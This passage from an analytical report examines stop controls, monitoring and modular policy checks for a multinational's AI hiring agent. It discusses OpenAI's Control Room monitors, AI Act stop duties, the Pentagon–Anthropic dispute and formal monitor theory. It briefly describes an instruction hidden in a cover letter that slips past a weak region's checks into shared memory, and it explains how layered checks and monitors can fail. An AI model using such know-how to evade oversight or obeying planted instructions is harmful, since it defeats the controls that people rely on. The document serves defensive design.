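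The speed of the switch matters less here than one might think. Let $r$ be the number of letters the agent sends per second, $d$ the time until someone notices the fault, $s$ the time the stop takes to work, and $h$ a period for which every letter waits before it leaves. The number of letters that get out is

$$n = r \cdot \max(0,\; d + s - h),$$

up to the size of the batch. With $d = 120$ seconds, $s = 35$ seconds and no waiting period, 155 letters go out. An instant stop would reduce this to 120. A ten-minute wait would reduce it to zero, and applicants would hardly notice the delay.

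### What OpenAI's 35 seconds covers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In research, OpenAI trains models without internet access and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI's Control Room system tracks research jobs that use a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious enough problem, they send the job's number to the central system. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can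 be delayed because the software stores permissions temporarily in a cache instead of checking with the central system every time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

OpenAI's *Control Room* counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, so the figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem. Monitoring for problems also takes extra computing, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at 20% during development.

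This kind of check alone wouldn't stop the rejection letters if one tool call had already released the whole batch, because it applies when a job requests more model output, and an email queue doesn't need any. The figure also doesn't cover customers' agents. OpenAI's public services run on a different, more centralised system with its own emergency procedures, so the multinational would have to ask its model provider how fast those procedures work.

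The central system also fails closed: if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs that depend on it get no model output until it is working again. This is sensible for research on powerful models, but if the multinational ran one such system for the whole world, a fault in Singapore would stop recruitment in Paris. Running one in each region would limit the damage, but the company would have to maintain four.

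### What the AI Act and California ask for

The AI Act's stop duties fall on different people, and California's proposal would add a government that can give the order itself.

| Rule | Who acts | What they stop | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | The system while it runs | When that person decides to intervene | From 2 December 2027 for hiring systems |
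| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Its own use of the system | When a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears | Same date |
| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider | A system it has already supplied | When it has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Same date |
| California's proposal | The developer, on the state's order | The model | In an emergency | Recommendation of 18 November 2026 |

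Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. The multinational uses its own agent, so it can do this by instructing its staff. If it sold the agent to another employer, it would need that employer's cooperation or some technical means of disabling the employer's copy. The Act doesn't require a remote off switch, but a provider that wants to be sure of meeting this duty has a reason to build one.

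European authorities can order a stop too. Under Article 79, a national regulator that finds a system in breach can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. California's proposal is designed for emergencies that need a faster response. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that AI companies prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. A state agency prepared the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and California's emergency services office.

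An order of this kind would go to the model's developer, and the multinational might hear of it only when the agent stopped working, possibly in every region. The multinational could prepare by testing a second model, though it would then have another core to maintain.

Article 14 requires a stop button that halts the system "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues think the article's assumptions about agents are naive. They doubt that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, or that they can always stop it and reverse its actions. A shutdown that depends on a triggering event works only if someone foresaw the event, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. They also point out that providers must design these measures, but deployers have no clear duty to implement them.

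The 120 letters support their argument about reversal. Their argument about halting is weaker for this agent, because its model can act only through the harness and a recruiter can pause the agent for a reason nobody foresaw. Article 14 also concerns the system's output, and a recruiter can reverse a proposed rejection until it leaves the company, which the waiting period delays. The criticism is harder to answer for an agent that trades shares or controls machinery, because it may have no time to wait.

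The company also has to define a safe state. For the hiring agent, a good one blocks outgoing messages and new rankings, leaves existing interview bookings alone, and lets recruiters continue by hand. Shutting down everything would be a mistake, because the agent's software also receives applications and keeps records that the law requires. Scheduled deletion can continue, except for files affected by the incident, which the company can put on hold if it has a legal ground for keeping them.

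### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Some customers consider a supplier a risk if it can change or stop its product. The US Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, took this view of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. A California judge noted in a March 2026 order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that Anthropic maintained Claude wasn't ready for safe use in either. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals court opinion at length, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the new contract language in January 2026. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,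 on 24 February and set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that this ban covered business unrelated to the military. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

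The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also said an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports, citing the opinion, that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

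Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude. It challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September 2026, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

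The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no hostile motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It answered the point about the kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely.

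The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that Hegseth could break with Anthropic entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic later received the evidence, responded and lost. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic campaigned for AI regulation.

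Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing an agreed restriction. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and predicts more uncertainty for contractors.

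The California court had reached the opposite result a month earlier under the other statute. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, calling the government's record "slim" and finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that statute's narrower definition of supply-chain risk, but held that they didn't control its reading of the 2018 law. The rulings are therefore compatible on the definition, but they are harder to reconcile on free speech, because the D.C. Circuit found a dispute over contract terms where Lin had found retaliation.

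On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

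Whichever side is right about the law, a supplier can limit what its customer does through restrictions trained into the model, without a remote switch. These restrictions operate without anyone giving an order, and they may change in the next version. The multinational depends on the developer for any change to them, because no regional module can remove a refusal trained into the shared model. It could negotiate the right to keep a version it has tested and avoid unwelcome changes for a while. But it would also miss safety fixes, and the developer might eventually stop supporting that version.

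### European fears of losing service

European customers worry about the supplier's government as well as the supplier. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself. The case still alarmed European officials because it suggested that an American sanction could interrupt an institution's work in Europe.

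Microsoft had tried to calm such fears a few weeks earlier. It promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it lost. Amazon's separate European cloud addresses the same fears.

California's proposal could strengthen these worries if it became law, since a state government could then order developers to switch off models that European companies depend on. The order would be meant for safety, but a company in Lyon would still lose its service. A local copy of the model would protect the company from this, but it could also keep a dangerous model running after its developer tried to withdraw it.

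### Four designs and the final say

The multinational has several ways to distribute its stop controls. The simplest is to give each region the only switch for its own configuration. The Paris office can then stop its agent even if it loses contact with headquarters, and headquarters can't shut that agent down. But if the central team discovers a dangerous fault in the middle of the night in Paris, it has to reach someone there to stop the agent.

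Giving the switch to several people makes a quick response more likely if any one of them can stop the agent alone. If each of three key-holders can respond within five minutes 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one can is $1 - 0.1^3 = 99.9\%$. If all three have to agree, the chance of stopping the agent in that time falls to $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$. But when one person is enough, the company will have more mistaken stops, and an attacker needs to steal only one key to halt recruitment.

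Under regional scope, an authority's order affects only the configuration it supervises. This settles most disputes about the hiring agent, but not disputes over the shared model or over an applicant in Lyon who wants a job in San Francisco.

When the authorities disagree, an automatic safe state blocks the agent's outgoing messages until they resolve the disagreement. This prevents further irreversible actions and preserves the evidence. But for a customer whose main demand is uninterrupted service, it has the same effect as stopping the agent.

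None of these designs works if two authorities each demand the final say over the same agent. Let $a$ and $b$ be their orders, each of which is either "run" or "stop", and let $f(a,b)$ be what the agent does. Authority A has the final say only if

$$f(a,b) = a \quad \text{whatever } b \text{ is},$$

and authority B has it only if

$$f(a,b) = b \quad \text{whatever } a \text{ is}.$$

When A orders the agent to run and B orders it to stop, the first condition gives $f = \text{run}$ and the second gives $f = \text{stop}$, so no software can satisfy both.

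When two authorities disagree about stopping the agent, the design determines which one prevails. With only a local switch, the local office does. If any key-holder can stop the agent, whoever wants to stop it prevails, but if all key-holders must agree to a stop, whoever wants to continue does. An automatic safe state favours the authority that wants a stop, unless the state expires after a fixed time, when the other authority prevails. Regional scope avoids the contradiction only when the two authorities supervise different configurations.

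The rule for restarting the agent matters as much as the rule for stopping it. If headquarters can restart the agent a minute after Paris stops it, Paris doesn't have the final say. Several people could therefore have the power to stop a configuration, but only the office or authority that stopped it could allow it to resume.

This arrangement satisfies every authority that only wants to be able to stop the agent, because giving one authority a switch takes nothing away from the others. Much of what the AI Act and Singapore's guidance call for is this ability to stop the agent. The arrangement fails when someone demands that the agent keep running. If the multinational sells its agent under a contract that forbids any outside interruption, and later has to disable a faulty system under Article 20 as its provider, it must break either the contract or the law. It can avoid this by making the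 promise of uninterrupted service subject to its legal duties, but a customer that wants protection from legally required shutdowns may refuse to sign.

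## Whether interchangeable modules weaken safety guarantees

A guarantee that engineers have established for the common core may fail in any region where they switch on a module, because the module changes what the agent does there. The guarantee is most likely to hold when the module only removes options from the agent and a single trace is enough to show a violation.

### Modules that only remove behaviour

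Take the core's ban on writing to anyone who has not applied. Let $P$ be the set of traces that obey the ban and $T_C$ the set of traces the core can produce, and suppose engineers have shown that $T_C \subseteq P$. If the EU module only removes traces, such as those in which a rejection goes out without approval, then the EU configuration's traces $T_{EU}$ are a subset of the core's, and

$$T_{EU} \subseteq T_C \subseteq P.$$

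The ban therefore holds in the EU configuration. The argument does not depend on what the module removes, so it applies to every region and to any combination of modules of this type. For example, the agent can apply the EU and California restrictions together for an applicant in Lyon who wants a job in San Francisco.

A module that halts the agent partway through a run shortens the trace instead of removing it, and the shortened trace may not have been in $T_C$. This is harmless if $P$ is a safety property in the narrow technical sense, meaning that any violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing that follows can undo it. If a whole run obeys such a property, so does any shortened version of it. The ban on writing to strangers is a safety property, but the requirement that every applicant get an answer is not, because halting a run early can leave some applicants without one.

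*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) drew the same conclusion for computer security: ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, and several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once. Schneider also noted that a stricter rule may block harmless runs, or in the extreme case all of them.

### What the agent does after a refusal

The assumption that $T_{EU} \subseteq T_C$ is often false, because a refusal changes the model's prompt and the model then tries something else. If engineers analysed the core with every call succeeding, $T_C$ contains no refusals, so every trace with a refusal is outside $T_C$.

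Suppose the EU module blocks an email to a job applicant because her mail provider is outside the EU. The core model still has to arrange an interview, so it emails another address it finds on her CV. That address belongs to her current employer, who learns that she is looking for a job. The core model never did this in testing because the first email always went out.

Defining $T_C$ more broadly fixes this, as the set of all traces the core can produce when the engine may allow any call, refuse it or refer it to a person, in any pattern. A regional module picks one of these three answers for each call, so its traces are a subset of $T_C$.

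This makes the analysis much harder. A run of 20 tool calls has $3^{20}$ patterns of answers, or about 3.5 billion, so nobody can test them all. Engineers need an argument that doesn't depend on what the model does next. If a check in the core compares every outgoing address with the list of applicants, the ban holds however the model reacts to a refusal. 10,000 test runs without a letter to an employer are much weaker evidence, because they cover only the conditions tested.

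### What a monitor can enforce

The policy engine is a monitor, and Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if its only power is to halt the program it watches. Such a monitor observes one run at a time, so it can enforce only rules that can be judged from a single run. It can't predict later steps, so it has to halt the program as soon as the run so far is unacceptable, even if later steps would have put things right. It also has to decide after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

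The engine can't enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Violations are easy to detect, but halting the program can't prevent them because time keeps passing. The GDPR's one-month limit for answering an erasure request poses the same problem. The engine can detect that the month has passed, but blocking the agent's next action can't undo the missed deadline.

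Five years later, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker) studied monitors that can also hold back actions and insert their own. Such a monitor appears to accept each action but queues it, then releases the queued actions once the whole sequence is acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction. It can therefore enforce rules that a run breaks temporarily, as long as the run keeps returning to compliance.

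The multinational, for example, might require that when the agent rejects an applicant, it changes her status, sends her letter and logs both actions, or does none of these. A run that has completed only the first step breaks this rule, so a monitor that can only halt the run would have to block that step, which would prevent every rejection. A monitor with a queue can hold the actions until it has all three, then release them together.

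The method fails for actions that need a response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. The engine can therefore hold back a rejection, which needs no reply, but not a request for a copy of someone's work permit.

Overlapping duties are a less obvious problem. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With one resource, a monitor can wait until everything is closed. With two, the program can always open one before it closes the other, so that may never happen. A rule that every applicant must eventually get an answer raises the same problem for an agent that receives 400 applications a day, because somebody is always waiting. The company can set deadlines and raise alarms, but the guarantee depends on the people who respond to them.

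### Modules that add behaviour

Much of what regulators want is action, and a module that acts produces traces that the core alone never could.

| Module | What it adds | Core guarantee at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A copy that the company keeps for four years | The company deletes every file after twelve months |
| Disclosure | A message that sends an applicant her file | Recruiters' notes never leave the company |
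| Access | A login that lets an inspector read traces | Only regional staff can read traces |
| Override | An exception when a named person approves | The ban has no exceptions |

The proof doesn't apply to any of these, because $T_r$, the set of traces in region $r$, is no longer a subset of $T_C$.

One module can add a lot, as rules that Joshi and colleagues wrote for AgenticRei show. In one example, an agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the head of security. The system appends this duty to the tool's result for the agent to act on. The module therefore adds an outgoing message and new text in the prompt, and that text can affect everything the model does afterwards. A module can also lift a prohibition, as the treasury authority's approval did for the payments agent.

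Engineers can recover part of the guarantee by changing the order of the checks. If the core's check runs last, just before the tool call, any action that a module adds has to pass it too. The agent can then produce only traces in $P$, whatever the module does. This protects the ban on writing to strangers, as long as the check covers every tool that can send a message and no module can switch it off. If a module can override the last check, the company should treat it as a change to the core and analyse the core again.

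Changing the order of the checks cannot preserve the deletion promise, because the retention module is meant to keep data longer than the promise allows. The company has to change the promise, for instance to "after twelve months, unless a listed rule requires longer".

Two modules that work separately can also fail when combined. Telephone engineers met this problem decades ago and called it feature interaction. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* gives a simple example. Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, both features work as their designers intended, but Carol's phone still rings because Do Not Disturb doesn't apply to forwarded calls.

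The hiring agent could do much the same. Suppose the Paris office adds a module that records when an applicant objects to automated decisions and sends her application to a recruiter. The Singapore office adds another that forwards rejected applicants to similar vacancies. A woman in Lyon objects, a recruiter rejects her, and the second module forwards her file to a vacancy in Singapore. If her objection was recorded only for the first application, the agent ranks her automatically for the second.

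Such faults are hard to find because of how companies divide the work. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) note that different developers usually add telephone features at different times, after developing and testing them in isolation. Four regional offices writing their own modules would work the same way. The FAQ sheet predicted that decentralisation and deregulation would create many new interactions in internet telephony.

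Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, describes feature interaction as a serious obstacle to adding features to telephone switches, but argues for making requirements more modular, in layers. The Lyon applicant's case supports this, because the fault disappears if the core stores objections in the person's record and every module has to read them from there.

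### Requirements that no single trace can break

The proof also assumed that engineers can judge each trace alone, which they can't do for some requirements. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a requirement on a whole set of traces a hyperproperty, and show that removing traces from the set can break one.

Their example is a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Keeping only the traces in which the program outputs the secret bit adds no new behavior, but the resulting program reveals the secret every time.

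A refusal that the agent gives in only one region can leak information in this way. Suppose hiring managers aren't supposed to know where applicants live, and any manager can ask the agent to summarise an applicant's career breaks. The core always answers. The EU module refuses, since a break may point to illness. If a quarter of the applicants are in the EU, and the agent also refuses 5% of the other requests for unrelated reasons, then a manager who gets a refusal can calculate

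$$P(\text{EU} \mid \text{refusal}) = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.05} \approx 87\%.$$

Each trace looks fine. In one the agent answers, in another it politely declines, and neither mentions a country.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows that removing one of a system's possible outputs can open a channel for information where none existed. When engineers connect systems that each protect secrets, the confidentiality properties studied in the paper generally survive if the systems run side by side or one passes its output to the next. They generally don't survive feedback, where each system's output returns to the other. An agent relies on feedback because every tool result goes back into the prompt, so confidentiality results for the individual modules don't establish confidentiality for the whole agent.

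Some stricter properties do survive feedback, including Separability, which requires secret and public activity to be entirely independent. The multinational could move toward Separability by making the agent refuse such summaries in all four regions, so that a refusal no longer depends on where the applicant lives. Protecting applicants in Lyon this way would deprive managers in Singapore of a lawful and perhaps useful function.

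Removing behaviour can also make an agent less fair, even when the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose the core shortlists 250 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women with similar qualifications. One region adds a module that only blocks actions, and it blocks a shortlisting whenever the software can't verify a continuous work history. It blocks 20 men and 100 women, so the shortlisting rate falls from 25% for both groups to 23% for men and 15% for women.

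Clarkson and Schneider also identify the hyperproperties that removing traces can't break, because every subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable. These include any requirement whose violation can be shown with a few finite traces. For instance, the company might require that two applications get the same decision if they differ only in the applicant's sex. A violation is a pair of traces in which two such applications get different decisions, and removing traces can't create such a pair.

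This requirement conflicts with the repair for refusals. To cover what happens after a refusal, engineers had to let $T_C$ include every pattern of answers from the engine. In some of those patterns, the engine blocks the woman's shortlisting and allows the man's. The broad version of the core therefore breaks the requirement, so the regions cannot inherit a guarantee from it. Engineers have to establish equal treatment separately for each configuration, with its modules switched on.

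Clarkson and Schneider turn a requirement that compares two runs of a system into an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of two copies running in parallel. The company can run two copies of the EU configuration on a matched pair of applications and look for the first step at which they differ for no good reason. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys later methods for specifying, checking and monitoring such requirements.

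An engine that keeps one record of all the company's runs can treat a year's work as one long trace, so it can calculate the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates so far and act on it. But no record can show whether refusals leak an applicant's location, because that depends on what the agent would have answered if she had lived elsewhere, and the record contains only its actual answers.

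### Locally compliant, jointly discriminatory

Can every part of a system pass its own check while the whole discriminates? *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, constructs a case in lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thin credit files, so lenders' estimates for that group are less certain. Each component of the lending system calculates a cautious score,

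$$\hat r = \mu - \lambda s_g + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is its estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, $s_g$ is the uncertainty for group $g$, $\lambda$ is how heavily it penalises uncertainty, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. It approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65, equally creditworthy applicants lose 0.09 points in one group and 0.195 in the other.

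The local check tests whether two applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same decision. They always do, so every component passes on every decision. Approval rates still differ between the groups, and the difference can exceed whatever limit the bank has set.

The paper illustrates this with a simulation of 200 components over 400 steps, repeated with 20 random seeds. The limit on the gap in approval rates was 5 percentage points, but the gap grew from 5 points to 41 without any local violations. A monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted the most cautious components held it at 5.2 points.

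These figures come from a simulation, not from any bank. Its components are simple formulas rather than language models, it steadily increases their caution, and the monitor sees the true gap without delay. The researchers say the size of the effect won't transfer to real lending. The counterexample is sound, and it is the basis for their general claim that passing the local checks doesn't guarantee an acceptable joint result.

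The counterexample depends less on having many components than the title suggests. Even a single component with this formula would approve fewer people from the thin-file group, and a local check that compared approval rates would have found the gap. The counterexample's check instead tested whether the procedure was consistent, although the concern was the outcome.

The multinational could repeat the mistake in each region. The ranking model may be less certain about degrees from universities it rarely sees. If every regional module marks down uncertain cases, and every office checks only that equal scores get equal treatment, all four offices will report compliance while applicants with unfamiliar degrees do worse everywhere. Someone has to compare outcomes across the whole company, which may be difficult if localization rules keep the files in separate regions, though regional totals would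 usually be enough.

A second simulation in the paper tested a monitor that compares the overall mix of decisions with an expected mix. This monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation became observable, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. But the simulation was designed so that harmless decisions shifted first, so the result shows only that such a monitor helps when that shift comes before the violation.

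### The weakest configuration

Suppose three of the multinational's configurations each let through 0.1% of attempts to make the agent leak a file, and the fourth lets through 5%. The average is about 1.3%, but an attacker who can choose a configuration can pick the fourth and succeed 5% of the time. Anything the regions share is therefore only as safe as the weakest configuration an attacker can reach.

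Applications can come under weaker rules in several ways. An applicant might apply through another country's website, or a manager in a hurry might reassign a vacancy to an office with fewer approval steps. If the Paris servers fail and the company's backup plan sends their work to Singapore, the applications could fall under Singapore's rules without anyone intending it. An instruction hidden in a cover letter might also get past weaker checks in one region, enter the agent's shared memory, and affect the agent in a region whose checks would have stopped the letter.

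If the configurations share no credentials, memory or files, a weak one endangers only its own applicants. The multinational can get close to this by giving each region its own email account and keys, and by making the Paris email service reject calls from other regions' configurations. Backup servers should load the rules of the region whose servers they replace. Any resource the regions still share needs protection strong enough for the weakest configuration that can use it.

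### When failures coincide

A shared policy engine creates the opposite problem, because a single fault affects strong and weak regions alike. Kaptein and colleagues call the engine a single point of failure and recommend spare copies, health checks and timeouts that block the action by default. They also warn that an attacker who takes over the engine could approve prohibited actions. A rule change takes effect for every agent at once, so a mistyped condition would immediately reach all four regions.

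Companies often add a second layer of checking to guard against such faults. How much it helps depends on whether the two layers fail in the same cases. Suppose each misses 1% of the actions it should block. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%.$$

If they always fail together, the chance is 1%, and the second layer adds nothing. In general, two layers that each miss a share $p$, with correlation $\rho$ between their failures, both miss a share

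$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent failures. If the agent proposes 1,500 rejections a year that the rules should block, this many would get past both layers:

| Correlation between failures | Share both layers miss | Unlawful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | One in about seven years |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | Between one and two a year |
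| 1 | 1% | 15 a year |

Two checks that read the same rules file will tend to fail together. Two separately written programs will too if both rely on the same label for health data, the same service for locating applicants or the same lawyer's reading of Article 22. For each pair of layers, the multinational should look for any single mistake that would defeat both.

As a partial solution, Schneider suggests having different parts of a system enforce different rules, so that each rule depends on trusting only one part. The email service could require an approval code while the engine checks the applicant's rights, and each would keep its own records. The company could also introduce rule changes one region at a time or run a separate engine in each region, though regional copies bring delays and upkeep.

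### Why external controls still help

Engineers can examine a small external control completely, which nobody can do with a language model, so none of this justifies putting the rules into the model instead. Suppose a recruiter must approve the exact text of each rejection letter. The control needs two states, "approved" and "not approved", and must handle four events: a recruiter approves the letter, a recruiter withdraws approval, someone edits the letter, or the agent tries to send it. A careful person can check all eight combinations of state and event by hand, including the easily forgotten case where editing an approved letter must return it to "not approved".

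Larger rule sets need software to check them, and program-verification tools already handle the class of simple machines that includes the controls Schneider describes. But these tools check the rule as written. Schneider warns that some ways of sending a message may be buried deep in the program, as the calendar tool's cancellation emails are, and a rule that omits them will still pass.

Engineers can deal with many interactions between modules by writing a contract for each module that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The disclosure module might guarantee that an applicant receives her whole file, assuming the file contains nothing about anyone else. The retention module might guarantee that recruiters' notes stay in the file for four years. If those notes compare her with other candidates, keeping them in the file breaks the disclosure module's assumption.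 A reviewer who reads the two contracts side by side can find the problem before either module goes live.

Contracts can also reveal checks that nobody performs. The engine's developers may skip checking addresses because they assume the email service will do it, while the email team skips it because they assume the engine already has. Once both teams have to write down their assumptions, they can see that the check is missing, and someone has to take it on.

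McLean describes a formal version of this approach developed by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. Each part's specification includes restrictions on its inputs, and engineers can use the parts' specifications to determine whether the whole system meets its own. The method covers only properties of single traces. Engineers could not have used any set of such specifications to detect that a refusal reveals an applicant's country, because each module would have met its specification.

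### Which guarantees survive

| Guarantee | What happens to it with modules | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never writes to anyone who has not applied | Holds in every region | The core's check comes last, and no module can override it |
| A recruiter approves every rejection | Holds where the approval module is on | No route from there to a configuration without the module |
| The company deletes files on time | Holds in a weaker form | A list of the exceptions that retention modules create |
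| Every applicant gets an answer within a month | Halting the agent can't enforce it, with or without modules | Staff who respond to alarms |
| Applications that differ only in sex get the same decision | Needs separate evidence for each configuration | Matched pairs, with the region's modules switched on |
| The agent shortlists men and women at similar rates | Can fail even if every module only blocks actions | Monitoring of outcomes across all regions |
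| The agent's answers don't reveal where an applicant lives | Fails if visible answers differ by region | The same visible answers everywhere |

Interchangeable modules weaken absolute prohibitions the least. A company can add and remove modules freely without endangering these prohibitions, as long as no module can change or bypass the final check. Interchangeable modules most weaken guarantees of equal treatment and secrecy, which matter at least as much as any prohibition for a hiring agent.

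How much the modules weaken safety guarantees depends on what they are compared with. With one strict configuration for the whole world, a refusal would no longer reveal a country, and evidence about fairness from one region would be more useful in the others. But the company could still only have estimated how fair its agent was, because nobody can prove how a language model will rank the next applicant. With modules, it needs four estimates, one for each region, and has to replace a region's estimate whenever a change to its rules could affect who gets an interview.

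## Testing each configuration and deciding when to split the agent

An estimate for each region takes many tests, and the number of possible configurations doubles with each on/off module, so ten modules give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The multinational would run only a few of these at once. Suppose it runs eight, one for each of its four places and four for applicants under two regimes (EU–California, EU–China, EU–Singapore and California–Singapore).

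Testing the policy engine alone in all 1,024 configurations is practical. Joshi and colleagues' engine makes a decision in less than 10 milliseconds, so software could check all eight combinations of state and event for the approval control, in every configuration, in under a minute and a half. Testing every configuration becomes difficult when the tests include the model, which is slower, costs money to run and may respond differently each time.

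### Covering every pair in six tests

Combinatorial testing uses a small set of configurations that together include every combination of a few settings. Two modules have four joint settings: both on, both off, and either one on alone. Ten modules form 45 pairs, so by the formula that NIST gives there are $2^2 \times 45 = 180$ pair settings to cover. Six tests are enough:

| Test | Modules switched on |
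|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each module is on in three of the last five tests, and no two modules are on in exactly the same three. Because three plus three is more than five, any two modules are on together at least once. Because their tests differ, each is also on at least once without the other. Both are off in test 1.

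The number of tests is roughly proportional to $v^t \log n$, where $n$ is the number of modules, $v$ is the number of settings per module, and $t$ is the number of modules tested in combination. Adding modules therefore requires few extra tests. Twenty modules with two settings each have over a million configurations, but eight tests can cover every combination of settings for any two modules. Adding settings increases the number of tests faster. Giving each module four settings instead of two roughly quadruples the tests needed to cover every pair, because $v^2$ becomes four times as large.

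The method depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. In studies from 1999 to 2004, described in NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most software failures, and combinations of three or more caused progressively fewer. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, none of the failures in thousands of reports involved more than six factors. An older NIST page calls such data "certainly not conclusive". LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites investigations in which testing pairs could identify 50% to 97% of faults, so a company that tests only pairs may miss 3% to 50% of them.

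The six tests would miss this fault, for example. Module A holds every rejection for a recruiter. Module F passes the request to a colleague in another region if no local recruiter is free. Module J hides applicants' files from staff outside the region. With all three on, a recruiter in Singapore has to approve a rejection in Lyon but can't read the application. Any two of these modules work well together, and no test in the table switches on all three.

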